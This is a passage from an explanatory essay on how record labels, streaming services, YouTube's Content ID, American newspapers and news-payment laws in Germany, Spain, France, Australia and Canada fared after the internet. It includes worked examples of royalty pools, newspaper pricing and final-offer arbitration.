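Apple's store also let customers buy individual songs instead of whole albums. In its first eight weeks, customers bought just over 46% of their songs as part of albums and the rest individually. Global revenue kept falling for eleven years after the labels licensed Apple, so licensing a service people liked does not seem to have ended the labels' troubles.

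### Spotify's terms

Spotify launched in Europe in 2008 and revived the subscription model, this time with most of the major labels' music in one place, a free version funded by advertising and, before long, a phone app. The labels negotiated tough terms with Spotify.

The labels asked for money in advance. In 2015 The Verge published Sony's 2011 contract with Spotify, under which Spotify committed to pay $42.5 million in advances over three years. An advance works as a minimum payment. If a service advances a label $10 million for the year and the label's music earns $12 million in royalties, the service pays the other $2 million. If the music earns only $7 million, the label keeps all $10 million and the service bears the loss.

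In the bad year, the extra $3 million doesn't correspond to any listener's plays, so an artist's royalty contract may give the artist no claim to it. Critics of the leaked contract emphasized this. The Trichordist, a blog that campaigns for musicians, disagreed. Its *Verge Leak Shows How Sony Let Spotify Get Off Cheap* (2015) argued that the guaranteed sum was low for a label of Sony's size and that Spotify's royalties had probably exceeded it, which would have left no surplus to dispute.

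Sony's contract also had a "most favoured nation" clause, which guaranteed Sony that nobody else would get a better deal on advances (GW Law, 2015). If Spotify offered a rival label more, it might have to pay Sony more too. Spotify's 2018 prospectus described similar clauses in its agreements with record labels generally. These clauses can push the labels' terms closer together without the labels meeting, which is part of what the Justice Department had feared from the joint ventures.

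The labels also became shareholders in Spotify. Fortune (2015) reported an estimate that Sony owned 5% of the company, in an article about a lawsuit over music by *American Idol* singers. The suit alleged that Sony had accepted advertising on Spotify instead of charging market rates for that music. Fortune stressed that the allegations were unproven and doubted that Sony would cheat artists to help a company in which it had such a small stake. Even so, a label can gain from a rise in the value of its Spotify shares without owing its artists a royalty.

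Universal has chosen to share that gain with its artists. Its board decided in March 2026 to sell half of its Spotify stake, and TheWrap's *Universal Music Group to Sell Half of Its Spotify Stake* (2026) quotes the company's promise to give artists part of the proceeds. Universal raised about $467 million from the sales in the first half of the year, and Music Business Worldwide's *Universal has sold a chunk of Spotify stock for around $467M* (2026) calculates that artists could receive about $131 million of it.

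These terms have lasted. In its annual report for 2025, Spotify estimates its future commitments under content licences at €2.7 billion, up from €1.7 billion in minimum guarantees at the end of 2017. Some licensors can audit the company, and some must consent before it enters certain new lines of business. The three remaining majors and Merlin, which negotiates licences for independent labels, supply about 72% of the streams that come from record labels. Losing any one major would leave a gap in Spotify's catalogue like those in pressplay's and MusicNet's, and each major can threaten to withdraw whenever its licence comes up for renewal.

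### How the pool is shared

Most of the money labels receive from Spotify is a share of its revenue. Spotify paid out $11 billion in 2025, about 70% of its revenue, according to TechRadar's *20 years ago this industry was fighting for survival* (2026). It divides the money pro rata, so each rights holder's share matches its share of all plays.

A hypothetical service has two subscribers who each pay $10 a month. The service keeps 30% and puts the remaining $14 in the pool. Ana plays a pop act 900 times and Ben plays a jazz trio 100 times, so each play is worth 1.4 cents.

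| | Plays | Pro-rata payment | Payment if each fee went only to acts that subscriber played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop act | 900 | $12.60 | $7.00 |
| Jazz trio | 100 | $1.40 | $7.00 |

Ben's subscription put $7 into the pool, but $5.60 of it went to an act he never played. If Ana doubled her listening the next month, the pool would stay at $14 and the trio's payment would drop to 74 cents, even though Ben listened as much as before.

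The right-hand column shows the main alternative, user-centric payment. It would help acts whose fans listen less than average and hurt acts whose fans play music all day. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, reports that economists who have modelled the two systems disagree about which is fairer.

Part of each payment goes to songwriters and their publishers, and the label pays the performers whatever their contract provides. In the UK, major labels' new contracts gave artists an average royalty of 23.3% in 2021. At that rate, and ignoring the songwriters' part, the trio would get about 33 cents of its $1.40.

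### Content ID

YouTube had a different problem, because its users uploaded music without permission. It responded with Content ID, which compares uploaded videos with reference files from rights holders. When Content ID finds a match, it claims the video and applies the policy the rights holder chose, such as blocking the video or taking the advertising money. YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* says that "monetize" is the most common policy for music.

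This amounts to a licence granted after the infringement, without the uploader having to negotiate or the label having to find the uploader. ASCAP's blanket licence had solved a similar problem for radio stations. Content ID can also count what people watch, and the labels might have used Napster's index in the same way.

Content ID has grown quickly. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* reported 722 million claims in the first half of 2021. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reported 2.2 billion in all of 2024, over 99% of them automated, and put total payments to rights holders since the system's launch above $12 billion. Claims rose another 14% in 2025, according to Van der Sar (2026) in *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Peukert found that by 2021 rights holders were choosing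 to earn money from more than 90% of claims.

In 2017 the RIAA, the labels' trade group, was still complaining that YouTube underpaid for music. Google's *Music on YouTube* says YouTube paid the music industry more than $8 billion in the year to June 2025, which is not far behind Spotify.

Uploaders have a different complaint, which is that software can recognise a song but cannot apply the four fair use factors. EFF argues that the big companies' demands for tighter control have harmed fair use. Van der Sar reports that uploaders rarely dispute claims but win more than half the time when they do. The people who object probably have the strongest cases, so their success rate doesn't show that most claims are wrong, but it does suggest that some of the money from undisputed claims is going to the wrong people.

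### Did legal services reduce piracy?

Peukert reviews the research and concludes that licensed services reduced piracy where enforcement could not. Several studies found that these services drew people away from piracy, and unlicensed music listening has fallen continuously since 2010.

One of the clearest tests he cites comes from December 2007, when the American network NBC took its programmes off Apple's iTunes store. Danaher and colleagues compared piracy of NBC's programmes with piracy of other networks' and found that the removal raised piracy of NBC's by about 11%. Sales of NBC's DVDs did not rise. People who could no longer buy a download apparently copied the programme instead of buying it in another form.

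Aguiar and Waldfogel found that Spotify displaced both piracy and paid downloads, and that the labels' gains and losses roughly cancelled out in the early years. A service can therefore reduce piracy without earning its suppliers more money.

The long decline in music piracy is weaker evidence, because smartphones spread in the same years and may have contributed to it. Still, piracy of films and television programmes has been slower to fall, and their viewers have smartphones too. One plausible reason is that film and television companies split their catalogues among competing subscriptions, as the labels did in 2001, while a single music subscription covers nearly everything.

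### The revenue curve

The table sets IFPI's figures for global revenue beside their value in 2025 dollars, converted at US consumer prices.

| Year | Revenue as IFPI reported it | In 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $26.6 billion | about $51 billion |
| 2014 | $15.0 billion at the time; $13.1 billion as later restated | about $18–20 billion |
| 2024 | $29.6 billion | about $30 billion |
| 2025 | $31.7 billion | $31.7 billion |

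Recorded-music revenue was about a fifth higher in 2025 than in 1999 in nominal dollars, but nearly 40% lower after adjusting for inflation. Changes in exchange rates make the comparison less precise, and some recent tallies put the 1999 figure nearer $23 billion, which would narrow the inflation-adjusted shortfall to about 30%.

British figures avoid the exchange-rate problem. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority reported in *Music and streaming market study final report* (2022) that UK revenue, adjusted for inflation, fell from £1.9 billion in 2001 to £0.8 billion in 2015. It then rose to £1.1 billion in 2021, still about 40% below the peak.

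Growth continues worldwide, and IFPI counted 837 million users of paid subscriptions in 2025. But it has slowed in the United States, the largest market. US wholesale revenue reached a record $11.5 billion in 2025, according to RIAA's *Paid Subscriptions Reach $6.4 Billion, 55.3% of Total US Revenue* (2026). Music Business Worldwide's *US paid music streaming subscriptions hit 106.5m in 2025* (2026) reports that this was a 3.1% rise when inflation was 2.7%, and that growth in 2024 had trailed inflation.

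Revenue also overstates how much worse off the labels are. Music Business Worldwide's *10 quick (and crucial) takeaways from IFPI’s Global Music Report 2026* (2026) notes that IFPI counts only the wholesale money that reaches labels, distributors and artists. A label in 1999 had to spend some of that money on pressing discs, shipping them and taking back the unsold ones, but it has none of those costs on a stream.

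### Who gained

Listeners have benefited most clearly. The Competition and Markets Authority found that the price of an individual subscription fell by more than 20% in real terms between 2009 and 2021, while subscribers got more music and better sound.

The major labels kept their position and still had over 70% of UK streams in 2021. Their profits had risen since the worst years of piracy, although the Authority found no substantial and sustained excess profits. Spotify has prospered more recently. MMR Magazine's *Universal Music Group cashes in on Spotify stake* (2026) reports that Spotify passed 300 million paying subscribers in 2026 and made an operating profit of $762 million in one quarter.

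Artists signed to the major labels now do somewhat better. IFPI's *Global Music Report* (2026) says that artists' share of the three majors' revenue rose from 31.0% in 2016 to 35.5% in 2024. In the UK, the share of the major labels' new contracts that gave the label permanent ownership of the recordings fell from 66% in 2012 to 26.4% in 2021, probably in part because artists can now release music without a label.

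But that freedom also brought in many more competitors. The number of artists releasing music doubled between 2014 and 2020, and the top 0.4% of artists took over 60% of UK streams in 2020. The Authority estimated that twelve million streams a year might earn an artist about £12,000, and fewer than 1% of artists reached that many. In 2025, 80 artists each generated more than $10 million in Spotify royalties, compared with one in 2015 (Moderelli, 2026, *Spotify Announce Record-Breaking Royalty Payouts in 2026 Loud & Clear Report*). Those royalties go first to the rights holders, so the artists may receive much less.

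Songwriters and their publishers increased their share of UK streaming revenue from about 8% in 2008 to 15% in 2021. The increase came out of the streaming services' share, and the labels' share barely changed. The Authority doubts that the songwriters' and publishers' share can keep growing this way, because any further large increase might have to come from the labels, which are in a strong position to refuse.

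Session musicians, who play on other people's recordings, gained the least. They usually get a fee for the session and have no right to royalties when people stream the song. In Britain and many other countries, they receive part of what broadcasters and public venues pay to play records. IFPI puts worldwide income from these payments at $2.9 billion in 2025, up 0.3% from the year before, while streaming revenue rose 7.7%.

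## Why did newspapers that saw the web coming still lose their market?

American newspapers went online early. Knight Ridder, which owned the *Miami Herald*, tried sending news to television sets in the early 1980s through its Viewtron service. In 1993 another of its papers, the *San Jose Mercury News*, began publishing on the dial-up service America Online (AOL). By 1996 most large US papers had websites, which were usually free to read. The record labels, by comparison, opened their subscription services only after Napster had shut down, and put many restrictions on them.

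Newspapers went online before most of their readers did, but their advertising revenue still fell from about $49 billion in 2005 to less than $10 billion in 2020, according to Pew Research Center estimates. Delay therefore can't explain their losses, though it is the popular explanation for the record labels' losses after Napster.

### Classified advertising and Craigslist

A town's leading paper was hard to displace in classified advertising because sellers advertised where the most buyers looked, and buyers looked where they could find the most ads. Classifieds brought in about 40% of an average newspaper's revenue, according to *Technology Shocks in Multi-Sided Markets* (Seamans and Zhu, 2010), a study of Craigslist's effect on local papers.

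Craigslist became a website in 1996 and for several years served only the San Francisco area. It added nine US cities in 2000, four in each of the next two years and fourteen in 2003. People could search its ads, and new ones appeared immediately. Newspapers could improve their own classified pages, but they couldn't charge less than Craigslist because nearly all its ads were free.

Craigslist reached some counties long before others, which allowed Seamans and Zhu to measure the damage it did to newspapers. Rivals such as eBay and the jobs site Monster reached the whole country at once, so their effects are hard to separate from everything else that changed in the same years. Seamans and Zhu compared papers that employed a classified-ad manager, and so probably relied heavily on classifieds, with papers that had no such manager, before and after Craigslist arrived.

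NYU Stern's *New Research Looks at Craigslist's Damaging Blow to Local Newspapers* reports that newspapers that relied on classifieds cut their classified rates by 20.7%, raised subscription prices by 3.3% and lost 4.4% of their circulation. Their rates for display ads, the larger advertisements that run beside articles, fell by 3.1%. Craigslist sold no display ads and published no news, so the losses had spread to parts of the business where Craigslist did not compete.

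Seamans and Zhu explain the spread with a small model. A newspaper sells to readers, classified advertisers and display advertisers, and it keeps the subscription price low because each extra reader makes its ads worth more. Let *m* and *n* stand for the numbers of possible classified and display advertisers, and *p* for the subscription price, on a scale where nobody subscribes at a price of 1. The most profitable price is then

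*p* = (4 − *m* − *n*) / 8

When *m* falls, each reader brings in less advertising money, so the paper charges readers more. Some of them cancel, and display advertisers then pay less to reach those who remain. The table shows this effect for an invented paper that starts with *m* and *n* both equal to 1 and then loses all its classified advertisers.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Best subscription price | 0.25 | 0.375 |
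| Share of possible readers who subscribe | 75% | 62.5% |
| Display ad rate (before = 100) | 100 | 83 |
| Profit (before = 100) | 100 | 69 |

If the paper had kept its subscription price the same, its profit would have dropped to 67, a loss of 33 points. The best pricing recovers less than three of those points. The model also leaves out the cost of reporting, which stays roughly the same regardless of the number of subscribers, so a real paper's position would be worse.

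Craigslist is the cause that economists can measure best, but it probably gets too much of the blame. NYU Stern estimates that it saved advertisers $5 billion between 2000 and 2007, or roughly $600 million a year. US newspapers' annual revenue from classifieds rose from $13.7 billion in 1995 to $19.6 billion in 2000, then fell to just over $5 billion in 2011. *The New Century Network* (Speer, 2013) presents these totals as all newspaper advertising, although they match the industry's count for classifieds only. Most of the missing money must have gone to specialist sites for jobs, cars and homes, or disappeared in two recessions.

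Newspapers responded to the loss by cutting their newsrooms. *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin) found that papers employed fewer journalists and managers after Craigslist arrived, and that editors who covered politics were especially likely to lose their jobs. Political coverage shrank and readership fell. People did not make up the difference with news from other sources, and their voting became more partisan. The study followed Craigslist across US counties from 1995 to 2009, using the same kind of staggered comparison as Seamans and Zhu.

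### New Century Network

In April 1995, when classified revenue was still rising, eight of the largest American newspaper companies announced a joint online venture called New Century Network. The New York Times Company joined a month later. The nine owners published more than 100 papers, and they invited others to join as affiliates. The network would run a national website with stories from local papers and sell national advertising across all the papers' sites.

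The nine owners each put in $1 million, and the total was less than a tenth of one per cent of what the industry earned from classifieds that year. Peter Winter, a Cox Newspapers executive, ran the venture temporarily. *Whither New Century Network?*, Outing's March 1996 column, compared Winter's job to herding nine cats. Almost a year after the announcement, the owners still had no agreed business plan or permanent chief executive, and most of the money was unspent.

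They eventually hired Lee deBoer, who had run HBO's international business, but affiliates could not sign an agreement until January 1997. Speer considers these delays more damaging than the quarrels among the owners. The two are hard to separate, because a board that can't agree on a plan is usually slow to act.

The network's news site, NewsWorks, opened in mid-1997 with a staff of 18 and articles from about 130 papers. Reviewers liked it, but *The New York Times* and Gannett's *USA Today* refused to supply articles because both companies wanted readers to visit their own national sites. Online music services had the same problem four years later, when pressplay and MusicNet each opened without music from some of the major labels.

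Two other decisions look worse in hindsight. NewsWorks' developers planned a search engine called On-Ramp because the network's research showed that search engines drew far more visitors than newspaper sites in nearly every local market. The owners couldn't agree to build it, and many affiliates distrusted search. John Papanek, the network's editor, recalled that some affiliates regarded free access to their articles as thievery. The owners also considered selling a 10% stake to Kleiner Perkins, a venture capital firm that later invested in Google. They voted five to four against the sale, partly because some feared losing control.

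In February 1998 the network closed NewsWorks, laid off half its 70 employees and said it would focus on selling advertising. A month later the owners shut down the network. InternetNews' *New Century Network Closes Down* (1998) reported that the network had more than 140 affiliates by then, but that its board saw no significant return and could not agree on a business plan. The venture had cost about $25 million, which fits Speer's account of nine owners each paying more than $1 million a year.

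Speer argues that a defensive attitude cost newspapers their chance to control search. He draws on Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation, in which successful companies neglect cheap newcomers until it is too late, but newspaper owners were watching AOL and Microsoft closely. On-Ramp also probably would not have become another Google, because it would have searched newspapers, and most of what people look for on the web was never in a newspaper.

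The refusals made some sense for each owner. *The New York Times* had more to lose than a small Oklahoma daily if readers could find its articles on a shared site. Tribune, Times Mirror and the Washington Post Company were building a separate business, Classified Ventures, to go after the advertising money directly. The failure of New Century Network is good evidence that competing newspapers found it very hard to act together, but much weaker evidence that acting together would have kept their market.

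### What fear did inside newspaper companies

Clark Gilbert, then at Harvard Business School, studied individual newspaper companies during the same period to resolve a disagreement about how organisations behave under threat. According to threat rigidity theory, they fall back on familiar habits and concentrate decisions at the top. But according to prospect theory, people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, so a threatened company should be bolder.

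For *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*, Gilbert (2005) studied eight newspapers owned by four companies, conducting 62 interviews, reading internal documents and observing people at work. He concluded that each theory was right about a different kind of inertia. Resource rigidity is an organisation's failure to move money and attention to a new technology. Routine rigidity is its failure to change how it works even after it has moved the money.

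While managers saw the web mainly as an opportunity, they gave it little money, because print was so profitable that almost any other investment looked worse. They began to spend once they believed the web threatened their existing revenue. But that fear also led senior managers to make decisions themselves, allow fewer experiments and rely on the staff and skills they already had. The result was usually an online copy of the newspaper, with articles from the print edition and advertising sold by the print sales staff.

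Gilbert's remedy was to put the online business in a separate unit. The parent company's managers could still see the web as a threat, which kept them funding the online business, while the unit's staff treated the web as an opportunity and tried things that a newspaper would not. Papers were more likely to set up such a unit if they had brought in outsiders when deciding how to respond. *Change in the Presence of Residual Fit*, Gilbert's companion study of a single newspaper organisation, adds that senior managers then have the extra burden of handling the contradictions between units.

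New Century Network fits the first half of this account better than it fits the remedy. Its nine owners were enjoying record revenue and did not yet feel much of a threat, so they gave it little money. The network was a separate company with leaders from HBO and *Sports Illustrated*, but the owners could still withhold their articles and vote down new investors. A separate unit also needs parent companies that will let it compete with the old business.

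### A replication that only partly agreed

Eight newspapers are a small basis for a general theory of how organisations react to new technology. In *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*, König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021) tried to repeat the result with long-term data on book retailers and telecommunications companies, which ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary* identifies as German booksellers and European mobile phone operators. Some of the companies did not behave as Gilbert's theory predicted.

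König and colleagues concluded that "threat" combines two perceptions that need not go together. One is whether managers expect to gain or lose from a change, and the other is how much control they think they have over it. Separating the two changed the theory in several ways:

- The prospect of an imminent loss released money only when managers thought they had a moderate amount of control.
- The prospect of a gain could release money too, if managers considered the change important and felt strongly in control of it. Gilbert had held that a sense of threat was necessary.
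- When managers expected to lose and felt they had little control, they could hold back money, and the shortage of money then made working habits harder to change.
- A separate unit helped because its staff developed an identity of their own, which made them feel that they had something to gain and could influence the outcome.

The third finding may describe many small newspapers better than Gilbert's original theory does. The owner of a country weekly in 2005 could see classified ads leaving but had no realistic way to stop them. Frightening that owner further would not have produced an investment plan. The revised theory is less tidy than Gilbert's, but it comes from two other industries, so it is a better guide to organisations outside newspapers. However, it was developed from the same cases that exposed the old theory's problems, so it still needs testing on new ones.

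Threatened companies can also be inventive in their old technology. *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?* covers the whole carburettor industry over twenty years, as electronic fuel injection was replacing its product. Carburettor makers responded with a burst of improvements. Such a "last gasp" can defeat the new technology, but it can also give companies false hope. Newspapers' false hope came instead from their classified revenue, which kept growing until 2000, five years after Craigslist began.

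### Could any strategy have saved them?

If newspapers failed because of bad habits and quarrels, better managers might have rescued them. The alternative view is that the web destroyed the conditions that had made newspapers so profitable, which no manager could have restored.

Athey, Calvano and Gans give an economic argument for this view in *The Impact of the Internet on Advertising Markets for News Media*, which traces much of the collapse in advertising revenue to how easily online readers switch between outlets. A furniture shop that wants to reach someone who reads only the local paper has to pay that paper's price. If the same person visits five news sites in a morning, the shop can choose among five sellers. If it buys ads on all five, it may pay several times to reach one customer. Each site's ad space is therefore worth less, even if people read as much news as before.

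The prices Speer collected are consistent with this. In 1997 *The New York Times* charged about $40 to display an online ad a thousand times. By 2010 the average for newspaper sites was just under $7. A paper would have needed nearly six times the traffic to earn the same money, and by then it was competing with Google and Facebook for advertisers. Those companies only began paying publishers later, mostly under pressure from governments.

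Still, some newspaper companies kept a large share of the classified business. In 2000 the Norwegian group Schibsted and several partner papers opened Finn.no, a website that competed with their own print classifieds and became Norway's leading marketplace. In the United States, Gannett already owned 27% of Classified Ventures, which ran Cars.com, and paid $1.8 billion for the rest in 2014.

These successes are evidence against the claim that no strategy could have worked, but they did little for newspapers. A year after buying out its partners, Gannett split into two companies, one with Cars.com and the other with its newspapers. Schibsted sold its newspapers to its largest shareholder in 2024 and kept the marketplaces. Classified ads had paid for reporting because both came in the same newspaper, and a successful classifieds website didn't need a newsroom. A company could therefore follow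 Gilbert's advice perfectly and protect its shareholders' investment, yet still lose its reason to publish a newspaper.

### Charging readers

The other way to replace lost advertising was to charge for articles online. New Century Network considered this but decided to rely on advertising, the usual choice in the 1990s. A paper that charged alone would have lost readers to the papers that did not, and competitors that agreed to start charging together would have risked an antitrust case, although many people in the business later called the decision not to charge newspapers' great mistake. The *Wall Street Journal* did charge from early on, but its readers needed financial news for their work, and their employers often paid for it.

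In 2011, *The New York Times* got around part of the problem by introducing a metered paywall, which let everyone read a certain number of articles a month and charged for more. Occasional visitors from search engines or links still saw advertising, while daily readers had to subscribe. Speer cites a report that the system cost more than $25 million to build, about as much as the nine companies had together spent on New Century Network.

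Digital subscriptions have worked very well for the *Times*. The company added 420,000 digital subscribers in the third quarter of 2026 and had 13.76 million subscribers in total (Owen, 2026, *The New York Times stays on track to reach 15 million subscribers*). It aims to have 15 million by the end of 2027. Revenue beat expectations, though the chief executive, Meredith Kopit Levien, had to answer questions about what AI might do to the business (Katz, 2026, *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines*). Many subscribers also pay for games, recipes and sports coverage, so the *Times* has in effect rebuilt the old newspaper bundle without the classifieds.

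A local paper can adopt a metered paywall like the *Times*'s, but it has far fewer potential subscribers. The *Times* can sell the same article to anyone who reads English. If a paper in a county of 20,000 households persuaded one household in ten to pay $10 a month, which would be a very good result, it would collect $240,000 a year. That would pay for perhaps three or four journalists if the paper had no other costs. The *Times* also competes for the same subscribers, and someone who already pays for one newspaper may not want a second.

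### The papers that closed

Local papers have continued to close while the *Times* has grown. The United States has lost nearly 3,500 newspapers and more than 270,000 newspaper jobs in two decades, according to figures from Northwestern University's Medill School cited in Poynter's *An alarming number of independent publishers and small chains closed papers*. In the year to October 2026, nearly three papers closed each week, according to Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026). The number of US counties with no local source of news rose by 26 to 238, which Medill's *Local news deserts skyrocket as newspaper closures escalate, even as startups emerge* (2026) describes as the largest increase in at least five years.

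Axios' *Independent newspapers disappear as private investment firms take over* (2025) reported that of the 136 papers that closed in the period covered by Medill's 2025 report, half belonged to independent chains with five or fewer papers, and only eight belonged to investment firms. This suggests that owners who cared about their towns ran into much the same trouble as other owners. The reasons given by Medill's researchers, as quoted by Poynter, include rising newsprint costs, falling advertising, little access to capital and the lack of anyone to take over when an owner dies. Many critics blame investment firms for buying newspapers and cutting their staff, and the closure figures don't clear those firms, since a paper can stay open with hardly any reporters.

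People in these places still want local news. *The State of Local News 2025* (Medill Local News Initiative, 2025) found that local news sites with no print edition are multiplying and that many are thriving. These sites have no presses to run and never had classified revenue to lose, and philanthropists support many of them. But Fortune (2025) reported that new sites were not opening fast enough to replace the papers that had closed.

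## What happened when governments made platforms pay for news?

Publishers that had lost advertising to Google and Facebook asked governments to make those companies pay for the news they displayed. Since 2013, Germany, Spain, the European Union, Australia and Canada have passed laws for this purpose. The laws differ enough to serve as a series of experiments, though the experiments are not independent, because governments and platforms learned from earlier attempts.

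| Law | What it required | How a platform could avoid paying |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2013 | A negotiated fee for anything longer than a brief excerpt | Shorten the excerpts, or get publishers to waive the fee |
| Spain, 2014 | A fee for excerpts that publishers could not waive | Close the news service |
| European Union, 2019 | Publishers' permission for anything beyond links and very short extracts | As in Germany, until the French competition authority intervened |
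| Australia, 2021 | Bargaining and arbitration for platforms that a minister designated | Sign enough private deals, or carry no news |
| Canada, 2023 | Bargaining and arbitration for platforms above a certain size | Carry no news; a platform could also fund publishers to escape the bargaining |
| Australia, 2026 | A levy on advertising revenue, which deals with publishers reduce | Sign deals |

### The case for payment and the case against

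An aggregator such as Google News lists headlines from many papers, usually with a link and a sentence or two of each article. Publishers argue that this excerpt satisfies many readers, who then never click. They also argue that they cannot bargain on equal terms, because disappearing from Google would hurt a newspaper far more than losing one newspaper would hurt Google.

The platforms reply that links bring publishers free traffic, and that publishers who dislike the arrangement can leave. In AdNews' *Meta argues the NBI will leave Australian journalism dependent on its revenue* (2026), Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, adds that news organisations post their articles voluntarily and keep all the advertising revenue from the visits those posts bring.

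Both arguments can be right. If a link is valuable to both the newspaper and the platform, the price depends on which of them can more easily do without it. Belgian publishers had already learned this. *What Do News Aggregators Do?* (Calzada and Gil, 2016) recounts that a group of them called Copiepresse sued Google in 2006 and won an appeal ruling in 2011 that merely linking to its members' sites was infringement. Soon afterwards the publishers asked Google to restore the links, and in 2012 Google agreed on condition that they did not sue again.

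### Germany's right to charge

The German law gave publishers the right to charge search engines and aggregators for reproducing their articles, but it left links and brief excerpts free. Publishers had to negotiate the fee themselves and could waive it.

VG Media, a licensing consortium of more than 200 publishers, sued Google and other aggregators in June 2014. Google refused to pay. In October it announced that it would show full excerpts and pictures only from publishers who let it do so for free. Axel Springer, a large newspaper group that had campaigned for the law, withheld a free licence for four of its sites, including *Die Welt*'s. Google cut back those sites' listings on 23 October, and Axel Springer granted the free licence on 5 November.

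The law did more harm to Google's smaller competitors, which received no free licence from VG Media. *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption* (Athey, Mobius and Pal, 2017) reports that GMX, Web.de and T-Online reduced or closed their news services. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law was unenforceable because Germany had not notified the European Commission before passing it.

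### Spain's compulsory fee

Spanish legislators made the fee compulsory to stop Google from playing publishers off against each other. No paper could then gain an advantage over its rivals by waiving it. AEDE, an association of daily newspapers, had lobbied for the fee, but an association of magazine and periodical publishers opposed it.

Google closed its Spanish news service on 16 December 2014, shortly before the law took effect. In a statement reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Did Google Shut Down Google News In Spain?*, Google said the service carried no advertising and could not support a fee. Google lost little by closing it, because its ordinary search engine still had a news tab with Spanish stories. AEDE soon urged the government to negotiate a solution with Google.

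Google News returned to Spain in June 2022. By then, Spain had adopted the EU's rules and allowed publishers to negotiate individually.

### What the closures did to traffic

Calzada and Gil compared the change in visits to Spanish news sites with the change in visits to sites in countries where Google News stayed open, mainly France and Italy. In the published version of *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, they estimated that daily visits to Spanish sites fell by between 8% and 14%.

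Their VoxEU summary for economists and policymakers, *News aggregators and the reform of the copyright legislation in Europe*, describes a loss that grew over the first six weeks. Regional papers, sports sites and less popular outlets lost the most, while business papers had no measurable loss. Advertising revenue also fell.

Athey and colleagues used the browsing records of more than 100,000 Microsoft software users in Spain who had agreed to share their data. They matched each Google News user with someone who had never used it but read the same kinds of news after Google News closed. Since the pair behaved alike when neither had Google News, any earlier difference between them was probably due to the service.

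One study found that losing Google News reduced its users' total news reading by about 20% and their visits to publishers' pages by about 10%. Small publishers bore nearly all the loss. Large publishers' total traffic barely changed, because readers opened those publishers' home pages more often but read fewer of their articles. This suggests publishers were partly right about substitution, since Google News's front page had been replacing some visits to large publishers' home pages.

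The two studies agree less closely than their similar percentages suggest. Calzada and Gil's figure covers all visits, but Athey and colleagues' 10% covers only people who had used Google News, so the loss across all readers must have been smaller. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Bad news for users* (2015) cites a report that Google News supplied about 5% of AEDE members' traffic. A fall much larger than 5% would mean that people also stopped visiting the sites directly.

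Calzada and Gil suggest that Google News had made readers aware of those sites. Their estimates were also sensitive to the comparison with France. In the 2016 draft, allowing for different national trends reduced the estimated long-term loss from at least 17% to 11%. Both studies also left out phones. The evidence that the closure hurt small publishers is fairly strong, but the size of the total loss is uncertain.

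In Germany, Calzada and Gil found no significant change in visits across all the sites that refused Google's terms, taken together, but visits to Axel Springer's sites fell by 8%. The company's chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, said that traffic fell by nearly 40% because of the downgraded search listings, and that traffic from Google News fell by almost 80%. The 40% probably refers to visits from Google's search results, since a fall of that size in all visits would have shown up in the study.

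These results support the platforms' claim that links bring readers. They are also consistent with the publishers' claim about bargaining power, because a newspaper that depends on Google for readers is in a weak position to demand payment.

### The French fines

The EU's 2019 copyright directive gave publishers a right much like Germany's, with an exception for links and very short extracts. France adopted it first. Google responded as it had in Germany, by refusing to show publishers' excerpts unless they let it do so for free, and most of them gave in.

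This time, the French competition authority treated Google's response as a probable abuse of its dominance in search. In April 2020 it ordered Google to negotiate in good faith with publishers who asked for payment. Google had to keep displaying their articles during the negotiations and could not let the talks affect how it ranked those articles. The authority fined Google €500 million in 2021 for disobeying the order and another €250 million in 2024 for breaking later commitments, partly because Google had used articles for its AI chatbot without telling the publishers.

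Google signed paid agreements with French publishers. German publishers had earned nothing from a similar right to payment, so the difference probably came from the French competition authority's order, which stopped Google from punishing publishers who asked for money. But a competition authority can make such an order only against a dominant company, and it has to keep enforcing it.

### How the Australian code worked

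Australia's News Media Bargaining Code of 2021 relied on a threat. It set out four steps:

1. The Treasurer could designate a platform after considering whether it had much greater bargaining power than news businesses, and whether its existing deals already contributed enough to Australian journalism.
2. A registered news business could then require the designated platform to bargain with it in good faith.
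3. If they could not agree, they went to mediation.
4. If mediation failed, each side submitted a final offer, and a panel of arbitrators chose between the two.

A designated platform could not drop only the publishers that demanded money. It could still drop all news.

Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia, and Facebook blocked news there for about a week in February 2021. The government then amended the bill so that, before designating a platform, it had to notify the platform and consider its private deals with publishers. Google and Facebook signed more than 30 deals with publishers, and the Treasurer never designated either company.

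### How final-offer arbitration moves the bids

An ordinary arbitrator can award any sum. If both sides expect the arbitrator to split the difference, each has a reason to exaggerate. A publisher that wants A$30 million from a platform offering nothing would ask for A$60 million. In final-offer arbitration, which American baseball uses for players' salaries, the arbitrator must choose one of the two bids, so an exaggerated bid is likely to lose.

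Suppose that both sides expect the arbitrator to value a publisher's news at somewhere between A$10 million and A$30 million a year, with every figure in that range equally likely. The arbitrator will pick whichever bid is closer to that valuation. If the platform offers A$10 million, the publisher's choices look like this:

| Publisher asks for | Publisher wins if the valuation is above | Chance of winning | Average payment |
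|---|---|---|---|
| A$50 million | A$30 million | 0% | A$10 million |
| A$40 million | A$25 million | 25% | A$17.5 million |
| A$30 million | A$20 million | 50% | A$20 million |
| A$20 million | A$15 million | 75% | A$17.5 million |

The publisher does best by asking for A$30 million. The platform raises its bid for the same reason. If it offered nothing against that demand, it would lose three times in four and pay A$22.5 million on average. Offering A$10 million reduces the average to A$20 million.

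The two sides therefore make less extreme bids, but the bids still differ. In this example, they end up at the two ends of the range of plausible valuations. If everyone expected a figure between A$18 million and A$22 million, the bids would be only A$4 million apart, and two companies that dislike risk would probably agree on about A$20 million without an arbitrator.

The calculation assumes that the platform has to take part. If carrying news is worth only A$5 million a year to the platform, it will drop news if it expects to pay A$20 million. Arbitration can increase a publisher's share of what news is worth to a platform, but it cannot make a platform that is free to leave pay more than news is worth to it.

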